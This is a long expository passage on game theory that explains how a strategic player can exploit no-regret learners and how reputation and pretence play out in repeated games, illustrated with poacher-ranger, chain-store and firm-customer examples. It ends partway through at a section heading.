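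*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that in general-sum games, no fast algorithm can find the manipulator's best sequence of actions, or even guarantee to come within a certain fixed amount per round of it, unless P = NP. That would mean that fast algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that seem to have none. The proof builds a game from a known hard problem, which is to pick as many points as possible from a network without picking two that are linked. In the game, the manipulator has to prepare each point before profiting from it, and the learner has extra actions that cut the profit if the manipulator prepares two linked points.

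Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the problem is hard against follow the leader even in zero-sum games, where no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff. They leave open whether this still holds when all payoffs are whole numbers that stay small compared with the length of the game.

These results concern the worst case, in games with many actions. For a small, fixed number of actions, Ahmadi and colleagues' method finds the exact optimum in time that grows as a power of T. Over 100 rounds, it needs on the order of 27 million basic steps with three actions per player, which is easy for a computer, but would need more than 10²⁷ with 12 actions each.

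A learner also can't rely on the difficulty of finding the best plan for protection, because a manipulator can profit without it. Playing up for half a game takes no calculation. Against a learner that remembers only the last m rounds and responds only to counts, Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that guarantees at least half of the best total when the manipulator's payoffs are never negative. If the number of actions is fixed, the method's running time grows only as a power of m. In zero-sum games against no-regret learners, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* finds that the myopic best response falls short of the optimum by at most the learner's regret.

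Not knowing the learner's rule is a different obstacle, which a longer game makes easier to overcome. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a manipulator who knows only that the learner uses one of N possible rules, each with a memory of m rounds. The manipulator tries plans designed for the different rules and gradually favours those with the highest payoffs. Over T rounds, it can guarantee half the best total, minus an amount proportional to √(NmT) and a smaller term that doesn't grow with T. The main loss per round from this trial and error is proportional to √(Nm/T), so a game 100 times as long cuts it to a tenth. The guarantee depends on a "blank" action that gives both players a payoff of zero and lets the manipulator clear the learner's memory between trials. Without it, a failed attempt could affect how the learner responds to the next one.

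## Which learners drive the manipulator's per-round gain to zero, and how fast?

Swap regret is the stricter test that detects the mistakes mean-based learners make after a manipulator has pretended for a long time. Learners that pass it push the manipulator's per-round gain over open commitment towards zero, but in some games this takes a very long time.

### What swap regret measures

To find a learner's swap regret, sort the rounds by the action it used. For each action, find the substitute that would have earned the most in those same rounds, then add up the improvements. If the rule f replaces action b with f(b), the total is

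R = max over f of Σₜ [u(aₜ, f(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one.

A version of rock-paper-scissors from Hartline shows the difference. A win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 for each player. Suppose the learner alternates between playing scissors against paper and playing paper against scissors.

| Learner's payoff | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors | Average |
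|---|---|---|---|
| Actual play (scissors, then paper) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always rock | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always paper | −6 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Always scissors | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Keep scissors, replace paper with rock | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single action would have beaten the learner's average of 0, so it has no ordinary regret. But it lost every time it played paper, when rock would have won, so its swap regret is 1 per round.

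### Why low swap regret limits the manipulator

Deng and colleagues proved in 2019 that a manipulator can't gain a steady amount per round over the Stackelberg value (SV) from a learner whose swap regret per round (r) shrinks to zero. Hartline's version of the proof also gives a rate.

1. Take only the rounds in which the learner played some action b, and treat the manipulator's actions in those rounds as one mixed strategy.
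2. Suppose no substitute for b would have done better in those rounds. Then b is a best response to that mixed strategy. The manipulator could have committed to the same mixture openly and earned at least as much, so its average in those rounds is at most SV.
3. Suppose instead that the best substitute would have earned ρ more per round. Then b is only within ρ of a best response, which leaves the manipulator more mixtures to choose from. Finding the best of them is a linear programme, and ρ measures how far its constraints are loosened. The manipulator's average in those rounds is therefore at most SV + C·ρ, where C depends on the payoffs in the game but not on its length.
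4. Average over the learner's actions, weighting each by how often the learner used it. The weighted average of the ρ's is r, so

manipulator's average payoff ≤ SV + C·r.

The proof doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so the manipulator can't exceed the limit by timing its moves. Deng and colleagues' original argument instead bounds the number of rounds in which the learner fails to best respond, by dividing the swap regret by the smallest loss in any such round. That loss depends on how the manipulator plays and can be tiny, so their argument gives no fixed rate.

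### Why the long pretence fails

In the game that Deng and colleagues built to defeat mean-based learners, C is 2. The manipulator earns 2 when it plays down against right and loses 2 when it plays up against right. It never profits against the learner's other two actions. If it plays down against right in D rounds and up against right in U rounds, its total is at most 2(D − U). Had the learner played middle instead of right, it would have gained 1 in each of the D rounds and lost 1 in each of the U rounds, a net gain of D − U. The manipulator's total is therefore at most twice the learner's total swap regret. Over 100 rounds, follow the leader had no ordinary regret but a swap regret of 45, and the manipulator earned 90, exactly the limit.

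A learner can keep its swap regret low with Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's method. It runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner was likely to play that action. In every round, each copy recommends a probability for each action. The learner then chooses its own probabilities so that it is as likely to follow each copy as to play that copy's action. For example, suppose there are two actions, and the first copy recommends action 1 with probability 0.9 and the second recommends it with probability 0.3. The learner plays action 1 with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

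Because these records are separate, a long pretence does not earn the manipulator a long profitable run. When the learner moves from left to right, the copy for right has almost no history, so the 50 points that middle would have lost earlier hardly count. Once the manipulator plays down against right, middle soon looks better, and the profitable run ends early.

For a learner with k actions and payoffs that span a range of h, Hartline gives an upper limit of 2h√(k ln k / T) on swap regret per round, where T is the number of rounds. In Deng and colleagues' game, k is 3 and h is 2, and the manipulator's gain per round is at most twice this limit.

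| Manipulator's gain per round | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gain against follow the leader | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Limit against a learner with separate records | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

At 100 rounds, the limit on the manipulator's per-round gain is higher than what the manipulator gains against a learner that uses follow the leader, so the limit guarantees the learner very little. After that, the limit falls as 1/√T, the same rate as against a Bayesian learner who expects deception. Unlike the Bayesian learner, this learner doesn't need a list of what the manipulator might be hiding.

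### How slow can the decline be?

The constant C can be enormous. Hartline gives the following example, with the manipulator's payoff first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator plays up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Manipulator plays down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the manipulator commits to playing up with any positive probability, the learner prefers right and the manipulator gets nothing, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner that tolerates a regret of r might still play left when the manipulator plays up with probability r/ε. The manipulator then earns r/ε per round, so C is 1/ε.

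Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner's swap regret per round is at most 1/√T. The upper bound on the manipulator's gain is then 100/√T, which at 10,000 rounds is still 1, the highest payoff in the game. The theorem doesn't show that the manipulator earns this much. To see what it could earn, suppose the learner uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 1/√T. This learner has low ordinary regret, which also means low swap regret when there are only two actions. The manipulator's best plan is to play up in every round.

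| Per round | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gain | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Actual gain | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The actual gain is lower than the limit, but it also hardly falls over the first 10,000 rounds. Each mistake lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.01, so the learner is slow to stop making mistakes that each earn the manipulator 1. The manipulator's total gain also keeps growing, from about 3,800 over 10,000 rounds to about 69,000 over a million, so the manipulator would still prefer a longer game.

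Much of the delay comes from a learning rate set for larger payoffs. A learner designed for payoffs of at most 0.01 could use a rate a hundred times higher, which would cut the manipulator's average over 10,000 rounds from 0.38 to 0.007.

The gain over open commitment can also be negative for a long time if the manipulator has to discover its best commitment by playing. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) finds that the number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision against a no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against some mean-based learners. Mean-based learners are still easier to exploit for a manipulator who already knows the game.

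### Can a learner be safe without low swap regret?

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a learner's total swap regret reaches R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a manipulator earns R/2 more over T rounds than T times the Stackelberg value.

In their game, the manipulator's actions give the learner that sequence of payoffs. In each round, the manipulator earns half of what the learner would have gained by following the best swap rule, so the manipulator's total is R/2. Against a learner that best responds, no swap brings a gain, so the manipulator earns nothing by committing openly.

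This result is about the worst game for a given learner. The same learner may be perfectly safe in other games, including zero-sum ones.

### What a manipulator earns in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the learner's ordinary regret limits the manipulator's extra gain, with no factor like C. In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis calculate how much a manipulator can gain against exponential weights with learning rate η, and find two sources of this gain.

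The manipulator's first source of gain is the learner's slow start, because the learner begins by spreading its play over all m actions and takes time to drop the bad ones. In a continuous-time version of the game, this adds at most ln(m)/η to the manipulator's total payoff, and the manipulator does best by repeating one fixed mixed strategy.

The second is that a real learner adjusts only between rounds, which adds at most ηT/2 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. In the earlier game of guessing left or right, without the option to sit out, the learner at first guesses each side equally often, so the manipulator plays left and averages 0. The learner then leans slightly towards left. The manipulator plays right, which earns about η on average and returns the learner to even odds. By repeating these two rounds, the manipulator earns about η/2 per round without giving up any payoff to pretend.

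Lowering the learning rate η makes the first source larger and the second smaller. If η = 1/√T in a game of T rounds, a manipulator who alternates in the guessing game earns 0.05 per round when T is 100 and 0.005 when T is 10,000. If η were instead fixed at 0.1, the manipulator would earn 0.05 per round however long the game lasted.

### When the learner has private types

Mansour and colleagues also studied games in which the learner has a type, such as a buyer's value for the goods on sale, that is drawn afresh each round and hidden from the manipulator. One natural defence is for the learner to run a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type, but they found games in which a manipulator still gains a steady amount per round against this defence.

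This defence fails because it sorts the rounds differently for each type. A manipulator that varies its play over time can present different mixtures to different types, which it couldn't do with a single open commitment. Its average payoff still can't exceed what it would earn if it saw the type and made a separate commitment for each. Suppose a seller faces a buyer whose value is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The best fixed price is 3, which earns 1.5 per round, while a seller who saw the value would earn 2. The defence therefore only limits the seller's long-run gain to 0.5 per round.

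The manipulator's per-round gain falls to zero if the learner meets a condition called polytope swap regret. The learner can do this by treating each complete plan (an action for every type) as a single action, but this can take a very long time. With three actions and ten types, there are 59,049 plans. Under Hartline's limit, with payoffs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a swap regret below 0.1 per round would take about 260 million rounds, compared with about 1,300 for three actions and no types.

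Mansour and colleagues left open whether the condition is also necessary. Rubinstein and Zhao, in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024), proved that a learner with high polytope swap regret is exploitable in some game, as long as it learns only from its own payoffs and no type is negligibly rare. That game may give the manipulator far more actions than the game in which the learner had high regret.

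Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found that a learner that can see the manipulator's actions drives the manipulator's per-round gain to zero if and only if its profile swap regret is low. This regret is zero if the learner's average record of play could have come from a series of stretches, with the manipulator committing to one mixed strategy in each and the learner best responding to it. The manipulator can't average more than the Stackelberg value in any such stretch, so it can't do so overall.

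Their learning algorithm runs in reasonable time and limits the manipulator's total gain to a multiple of √(dT), where d is the number of dimensions in the players' strategies. For a learner with three actions and ten types, 30 numbers describe a strategy, far fewer than the 59,049 plans. The result also covers games with several moves per round, such as poker.

### When there are several learners

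The benchmark needs to change when there is more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the manipulator earns less than its Stackelberg value, which is what it gets when the learners respond to its commitment with a Nash equilibrium. The manipulator can still guarantee a value based on correlated equilibria, in which the learners' actions may depend on one another.

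In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) compare the manipulator's payoff with what it would earn by playing the best fixed mixed strategy against the same learners. They show that low swap regret for each learner separately isn't enough to drive the manipulator's per-round gain over this benchmark to zero. In their example, two learners each try to match the manipulator's choice of 0 or 1, and the manipulator earns 1 when the learners disagree. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method, so they always have the same probability of playing 1, but they randomise separately. They disagree most often when that probability is one half, in which case they disagree half the time.

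The manipulator can hold it there by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1. Tossing a coin works less well, because streaks of the same result pull both learners towards the same action. The gain from alternating doesn't shrink to zero, although the proof guarantees only about 0.00001 per round. A rough calculation suggests that the true figure is nearer 0.015.

Collina and colleagues also give the learners a joint defence that needs no shared randomness. In each round, the learners use the public history to compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, and each plays its part. After T rounds, the average pattern of play is within √(2/T) of the patterns that could arise if the manipulator used fixed mixed strategies and the learners responded with Nash equilibria. With three players, two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the manipulator can earn at most 4/√T more per round than the best of those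 patterns would give it. This bound, which has no factor like 1/ε, is 0.04 per round over 10,000 rounds.

The defence takes a lot of computation because Nash equilibria can be very hard to find in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that no fast method can give this protection in all games unless a fast randomised method for finding Nash equilibria also exists.

### When budgets link the rounds

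All these results assume that a player's action in one round doesn't change its options in later rounds. A budget breaks this assumption, because the learner must choose between spending now and saving for a better opportunity without knowing whether one will come. No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent, so none can guarantee low swap regret either.

The benchmark also changes if the manipulator has a budget. Suppose it can spend an average of 1 per round, and steady strategies that spend 0, 1 and 2 per round earn 0, 3 and 10 per round respectively. Spending 2 per round for half the game and nothing for the other half earns an average of 5, which is more than the 3 it would earn by spending 1 throughout. Fikioris and colleagues therefore allow the benchmark to have two phases, each with its own openly announced mixed strategy, since changing strategy partway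 through need not involve deception.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, by the same three researchers, gives a learning algorithm that limits the manipulator's total gain over this benchmark to a multiple of √T, whatever the payoffs. The learner forecasts the manipulator's play and chooses the best response its budget allows. It checks its forecasts separately for each response they led to, much as the earlier method keeps a separate record for each action.

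A much simpler rule works in repeated second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The learner bids a fixed fraction of its value, raising the fraction after it underspends and lowering it after it overspends. Fikioris and colleagues prove that the manipulator's total gain against this learner grows no faster than T^(2/3). In a game 100 times as long, the limit on the gain per round falls to about a fifth of its previous value, compared with a tenth under the √T limit. The proof assumes that the learner's value for an item is either zero or more than a tiny fraction of the manipulator's. Without that assumption, the total gain can grow almost in proportion to T.

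## When does a longer game make pretending more profitable per round?

A longer game makes pretending more profitable per round when the learner draws a lasting conclusion from a few early rounds. The manipulator takes most of its losses from the deception at the start and benefits in every later round, so a longer game spreads those losses over more profitable rounds. This can happen when the learner studies the manipulator for a while and then fixes its policy, or when the manipulator builds a reputation that its opponents would rather not test. Learners with low swap regret, by contrast, push the manipulator's gain towards zero because they keep correcting their mistakes for as long as the game lasts.

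### A ranger who learns once

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who tries different patrols, sees which target the attacker chooses each time, and settles on the patrol that seems best. In an adapted version of its example, one ranger guards two sites and loses 1 whenever a raid succeeds. The poacher gains 3 from a successful raid on the north site and 1 from a successful raid on the south site. He gains nothing if she catches him.

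If the ranger knew these payoffs, she would guard the north three-quarters of the time. Either site would then be worth 0.75 to the poacher, and with the usual tie rule he would go north, so she would lose 0.25 on average. Suppose instead that while she is learning, he behaves as if a raid in the north were worth only 1. She will divide her time equally between the sites, so he can raid the north for an average of 1.5, and her average loss doubles to 0.5.

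Gan and colleagues leave out what both players gain or lose during the learning phase, because they expect it to be short compared with the time the final patrol stays in use. In a short game, these rounds can matter. Suppose the ranger tries seven patrols, guarding the north 50% of the time, then 55%, and so on up to 80%. She then permanently adopts the highest of these figures at which the poacher still went north. An honest poacher goes north up to 75%. One who pretends to value the sites equally goes north only at 50%. He gives up 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 by going south in the next four rounds, and nothing in the last two. After that, he earns 0.75 more per round than the honest poacher, so

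G(T) = 0.75 × (T − 7) − 2.

| | T = 8 | T = 16 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-round gain over honest play | −0.16 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Pretending lowers the poacher's total payoff in any game of fewer than ten rounds. In longer games it raises his total, and his average gain per round rises towards 0.75 as the game gets longer.

### What should the poacher make the ranger believe?

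Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the cautious maximin patrol. Here, that means dividing her time equally between the two sites, which limits her expected loss to 0.5 wherever the poacher goes. Whatever he pretends to want, she won't choose a patrol that she expects to be worse than this. If he keeps behaving as she expects, she therefore guards the site he raids at least half the time. The maximin patrol guards each site exactly half the time, so he can't do better than to induce it and raid the north.

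When the maximin patrol leaves no target completely open or completely safe, one of the poacher's best lies is to pretend that the game is zero-sum. This makes the ranger's learning pointless, because it leads her to the maximin patrol, which she could have worked out without knowing anything about the poacher.

The attacker also has to keep acting like the false type after the learning phase, because Gan and colleagues assume that a change in behaviour would alert the defender. In the example, the poacher loses nothing by doing this. Someone who valued the sites equally would be indifferent between them under an equal patrol, so going north doesn't reveal his true preference.

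The ranger can exploit this by guarding the south 49% of the time instead of 50%. A poacher who valued the sites equally would now strictly prefer the south. The real poacher must either go there too, earning only 0.51 per round, or go north and expose the lie. Honesty would have earned him 0.75, so pretending now loses him 0.24 in every later round.

She can't make the same change to every patrol, though. If she guarded the north 75% of the time and the south 24%, an honest poacher would go south, and her expected loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.76. Gan and colleagues therefore have the defender choose a patrol in advance for each type the attacker might appear to be. Their algorithm quickly finds the best such policy by their measure of quality. In randomly generated games, defenders who used their methods did much better than defenders who ignored possible manipulation.

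### A chain store that fights its rivals

Reputation can have a similar effect even when the learner keeps learning and knows that the manipulator may be pretending. The classic example is a chain store that faces a series of potential rivals. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analysed a version in which each rival sees all earlier play before deciding whether to enter the market. If a rival enters, the store can give way or start a price war. The payoffs below are one case of their model.

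| | Rival's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, store fights | −0.5 | −1 |

The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the store can't scare off later rivals by fighting the first few. The store has no reason to fight the last rival, so that rival will enter whatever happened earlier. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore can't deter the last one, so the store has no reason to fight that rival either, and the same argument applies to every earlier rival. Every rival enters, the store always gives way, and it earns nothing however long the game lasts.

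Kreps and Wilson suppose that the rivals see a small probability μ that the store is "strong", meaning that it does better in the short run by fighting than by giving way. An ordinary store can then pretend to be strong. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a rival stays out if the probability that the store is strong is greater than (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of rivals left, including that one. If μ is 1/10, rivals stay out while at least four are left, because 1/10 is greater than 1/16 but less than 1/8.

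When three rivals are left, the next one enters, and an ordinary store fights with probability 1/3. Because a strong store always fights, seeing a fight raises the following rival's estimate of the probability that the store is strong from 1/10 to 1/4. That rival is then indifferent and stays out half the time, which is worth 1 to the store on average and exactly repays the cost of the fight. With four left, a fight would again only repay its cost, but an ordinary store would fight about 78% of the time if challenged, which is enough to keep the rival out. With five or more left, a fight would protect more future profit than it would cost, so an ordinary store would always fight if challenged, and the rivals, expecting this, stay out.

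The store's expected total is 2 × (N − 3) in a game with N rivals. If μ is only 1/1,000, rivals stay out until nine are left, and the total is 2 × (N − 9).

| Store's payoff per round | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt about the store | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| μ = 1/1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 2 |
| μ = 1/10 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 2 |

If the initial probability is a hundred times smaller, the store has only six fewer profitable rounds, however many rivals there are. The store also gives up very little profit to keep up the pretence, because it doesn't have to fight while the rivals stay out.

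These rivals expect deception, like the learner in Aumann and Maschler's games, yet the store's gain doesn't shrink. The rivals may be wrong about the store's motives, but they are right about what it would do, and staying out is their best response to a store that is likely to fight. The reputation earns the store no more than publicly committing to fight every rival would, which is 2 per round. When μ is 1/10, the store earns 6 less in total than it would with that commitment, and the shortfall per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

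The result is the same if one rival gets N chances to enter, unless the store is also unsure about the rival. Kreps and Wilson consider a rival that might profit from entering even if the store fights. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. The rival may keep entering and the store may keep fighting, both losing money each round, until one of them gives in.

### How many fights does a reputation take?

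In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), every store that chooses freely would rather share a market than fight over it, but rivals think there is a small chance that the store fights automatically. Rivals also differ in how much they could earn elsewhere, so one with poor alternatives may enter despite a high risk of a fight. An early challenge is especially likely if rivals think the store might be one that never fights.

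A store that is willing to fight when a given number of markets remain is also willing to fight when more remain. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a reputation is worth more, and worth paying more for, when the store can use it more times.

They also limit how many challenges a store can face if it always fights. Suppose a rival earns 1 by entering without a fight, 0 if the store fights, and at least 0.75 by staying out. Each fight makes later rivals more confident that the store will fight again, and so less willing to enter. If the initial chance that the store is an automatic fighter is about one in a thousand, at most four rivals will enter. If it is one in a million, at most nine will, and if it is one in a billion, at most 14. These limits are the same for 20 markets as for 20,000.

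### A limit on the number of sceptical rounds

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a similar limit that applies far beyond price wars. Their manipulator faces a series of opponents who each play once and see all earlier play. The opponents initially believe with probability μ that they face a committed type, which always plays the action the manipulator would most like to commit to.

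Suppose the manipulator plays that action in every round. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof that there can be at most

ln μ / ln η

rounds in which the opponents thought the action had a probability of η or less. By Bayes' rule, after each round

new belief in the committed type = old belief / probability they gave to the action.

If they gave the action a probability of 1/2 or less, seeing it at least doubles their belief that they are facing the committed type. Starting from 0.01, six doublings take this belief to 0.64. A seventh would take it above 1, which is impossible, so there can be at most six such sceptical rounds, whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten thousand. These rounds don't have to come at the beginning.

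*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates the result with a firm that chooses how hard to work and customers who each choose between a customised and a standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works hard | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm shirks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Customers choose the customised product only if they think the firm is at least 50% likely to work hard. If the game has a fixed length and customers are sure the firm is ordinary, meaning not committed to hard work, it always shirks and earns 1 per round. If customers see a 1% chance that the firm is committed, an ordinary firm can work hard throughout. At worst, it then earns 0 in six rounds and 2 in all the others, an average of 2 − 12/T. The firm always has this option, so it earns at least this average in every equilibrium.

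This pretence lowers the firm's payoff at the start, and the firm also gives up 1 in every round by working hard. Its average payoff per round still rises with the length of the game, because it gets 2 more in each round from a customer who trusts it.

### When is a more ambitious pretence worthwhile?

The firm could earn more by imitating a type that works hard only two-thirds of the time. Customers who were convinced of this would still buy the customised product, and the firm would average 2.33 instead of 2. But convincing them takes longer, because a firm that sometimes shirks looks more like one that customers shouldn't trust.

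Mailath and Samuelson measure customers' forecasting errors with relative entropy, which is 0 when a forecast matches the true probabilities and grows as the forecast gets worse. If the firm imitates a committed type, the expected errors over the whole game add up to at most −ln μ, or 4.6 when μ is 0.01. A customer who buys the standard product from a firm that always works hard makes an error of at least 0.69, so customers can buy it only about six times. If the firm works hard two-thirds of the time, the minimum error is 0.057, and customers can buy the standard product about 81 times on average.

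Unreliable information also slows the firm down. Suppose customers can't see how hard the firm works but see a review that is good two-thirds of the time after hard work and one-third of the time after shirking. A firm that always works hard may again face sceptical customers for about 81 rounds.

The table shows the payoff per round that each strategy guarantees if customers initially give the imitated type a probability of 1%.

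| Strategy | T = 8 | T = 16 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always works hard, customers see effort | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Works hard two-thirds of the time, customers see effort | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Always works hard, customers see only reviews | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

These are worst-case figures, so the firm may do better, especially in short games. When customers can see effort, always working hard guarantees the firm a higher payoff in games of up to about 450 rounds, but imitating the firm that sometimes shirks guarantees more in longer games. A longer game can therefore make a slower but more profitable pretence worthwhile.

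### When customers never get to see the evidence

A manipulator can't build a reputation if its opponents avoid the situations in which it could prove itself. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the customer decides whether to buy before the firm decides how hard to work, and a customer who doesn't buy learns nothing about the firm's effort. There is an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns nothing, even though customers think it might be committed to hard work. The firm would willingly accept lower payoffs at first to build a reputation, but it can't show its effort if nobody buys.

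Vong (2026) showed in *The fragility of reputation effects* that a small mistake in customers' expectations can also prevent a lasting reputation. Suppose a firm gets good reviews 80% of the time when it works hard and 30% of the time when it shirks. Even a very patient firm can earn at most 1.6 per round if there is no committed type, but it can earn close to 2 if there is one and customers' expectations are correct. If customers instead think a committed firm would get good reviews 81% of the time, the limit for a very patient firm falls back to 1.6.

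The firm can't produce good reviews 81% of the time, however hard it works. Over a long enough period, its record will look more like a hard-working ordinary firm's than like that of the committed firm customers have in mind. By a rough calculation, the reviews from about 7,000 rounds of hard work would cut the odds that the firm is the committed type, rather than a hard-working ordinary firm, by a factor of ten. The mistake would therefore matter little over a hundred rounds but a great deal over a hundred thousand.

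Vong proves that a reputation has value if and only if some mixture of the firm's actions could produce the reviews that customers expect from the committed type. For example, if the committed type works hard only 75% of the time and customers slightly overestimate its reviews, an ordinary firm can match their expectations by working hard a little more often than that.

### Why do some reputations fade?

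Even when customers have correct expectations, a reputation may not last forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002) studied an endless version of the firm's game in which customers see only imperfect signals of the firm's effort. If customers could see effort directly, one lapse would expose an ordinary firm, and the fear of exposure could keep it working hard indefinitely. With imperfect signals, a bad review might be the result of bad luck rather than low effort.

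Once customers have seen a long record, one more review hardly changes their opinion, so an ordinary firm can shirk occasionally at almost no risk to its reputation. But repeated lapses change the pattern of reviews. Cripps and colleagues prove that customers eventually become virtually certain that the firm is ordinary, unless the behaviour it imitates would have been an equilibrium strategy anyway.

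In some equilibria, the firm eventually shirks in every round and earns 1 each time. Its average payoff over very many rounds therefore falls back towards 1, so the gain per round from reputation can rise at first and then shrink towards zero. A patient firm's payoff, valued from the start of the game, can still be close to 2 because the reputation fades late and the firm gives distant rounds less weight.

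This doesn't contradict the guarantees in the earlier table. They assume a game of T rounds in which the firm cares equally about every round, so a longer game also gives the firm more reason to protect its reputation. In the endless game, the firm's concern for the future stays the same while its record keeps growing.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations could last if customers had a continuing reason for doubt. For example, if a firm occasionally changed hands, even a long record wouldn't settle what the current owner is like. New reviews would then continue to influence customers, so an ordinary owner would have a reason to keep working hard.

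### Trust that can be betrayed only once

Unlike a chain store, which can use its reputation repeatedly, a false friend may be able to use one only once. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models people who earn trust by repeatedly giving accurate information or performing useful services, and identifies when they benefit from exploiting that trust.

Suppose a borrower repays every loan until the last round, then disappears with the money. If we ignore interest, repaying the earlier loans earns him nothing, so his total gain is the size of the last loan. The table shows how his gain per round depends on how the loans grow.

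| Size of the loans | T = 4 | T = 8 | T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 2 | 16 | 2,048 |

If the loans stay the same size, the borrower gains 10 however long he waits, so his gain per round shrinks towards zero. He might as well take the first loan and disappear, unless the lender requires a good record before lending. Growing loans give him a reason to wait, but his gain per round rises only if the last loan grows faster than the number of rounds.

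*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows why growing stakes, such as larger and larger loans, can suit both sides even when one suspects the other of pretending. In the model, an adviser tells a manager whether the right decision in each round is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. The manager may secretly prefer a decision that is higher by b. A biased manager can pretend to be unbiased by making the decision the adviser wants, but a single self-serving decision exposes her, and the adviser then stops giving her useful information.

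Each player's loss is the stakes multiplied by the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one that player prefers. Pretending for one more round therefore loses the manager b² times the current stakes. It also preserves the adviser's help for the next round, which is worth 1/4 of the next round's stakes, because without it she would have to aim halfway between two equally likely answers. These amounts are equal when

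next stakes = 4b² × current stakes.

When b is 1, for example, the stakes have to quadruple from one round to the next. Atakan and colleagues find that if the possible bias is large and the manager's initial reputation is poor, the stakes start small and rise in this way in the best equilibrium for both players. A biased manager is then indifferent between pretending and betraying the adviser, and sometimes does each. The adviser accepts the risk because accurate information leads even a biased manager to make decisions that are better for the adviser.

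Both players prefer to spread the stakes over as many rounds as possible, but the total stakes in this model are fixed, so extra rounds only divide them more finely. With b equal to 1 and many rounds, about three-quarters of the total stakes depend on the last decision. The manager's total gain from pretending can't exceed a fixed amount, so her gain per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, unless a longer relationship also raises the total stakes.

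## How do patience, delay and an unknown end date change the gain?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the manipulator values payoffs in all rounds equally and knows how many rounds there will be. A manipulator that cares less about later rounds has less to gain from a long pretence. One that doesn't know when the game will end can't time its final moves.

### How far ahead does the manipulator look?

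A manipulator with discount factor γ treats a payoff one round later as worth γ times the same payoff now. In a very long game, the weights on all the rounds add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

This sum is the effective horizon, written T_γ. It is 10 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, whether the game lasts ten thousand rounds or a million. If the manipulator doesn't discount, T_γ equals T. Discounting can also account for the chance that the game ends. A poacher who has a 10% chance of leaving the area for good after each raid should use a γ of 0.9 even if he is patient.

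The poacher who misled a ranger during seven trial patrols gave up 2 in total and then earned 0.75 more in every later round. With a γ of 0.9, pretending is still worthwhile in a long game, since the later gains are worth 3.6 to him at the start, compared with 1.6 for the sacrifices. With a γ of 0.8, the gains are worth 0.8 and the sacrifices are worth 1.3, so he should be honest even if the game never ends.

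### What if the learner waits before using what it sees?

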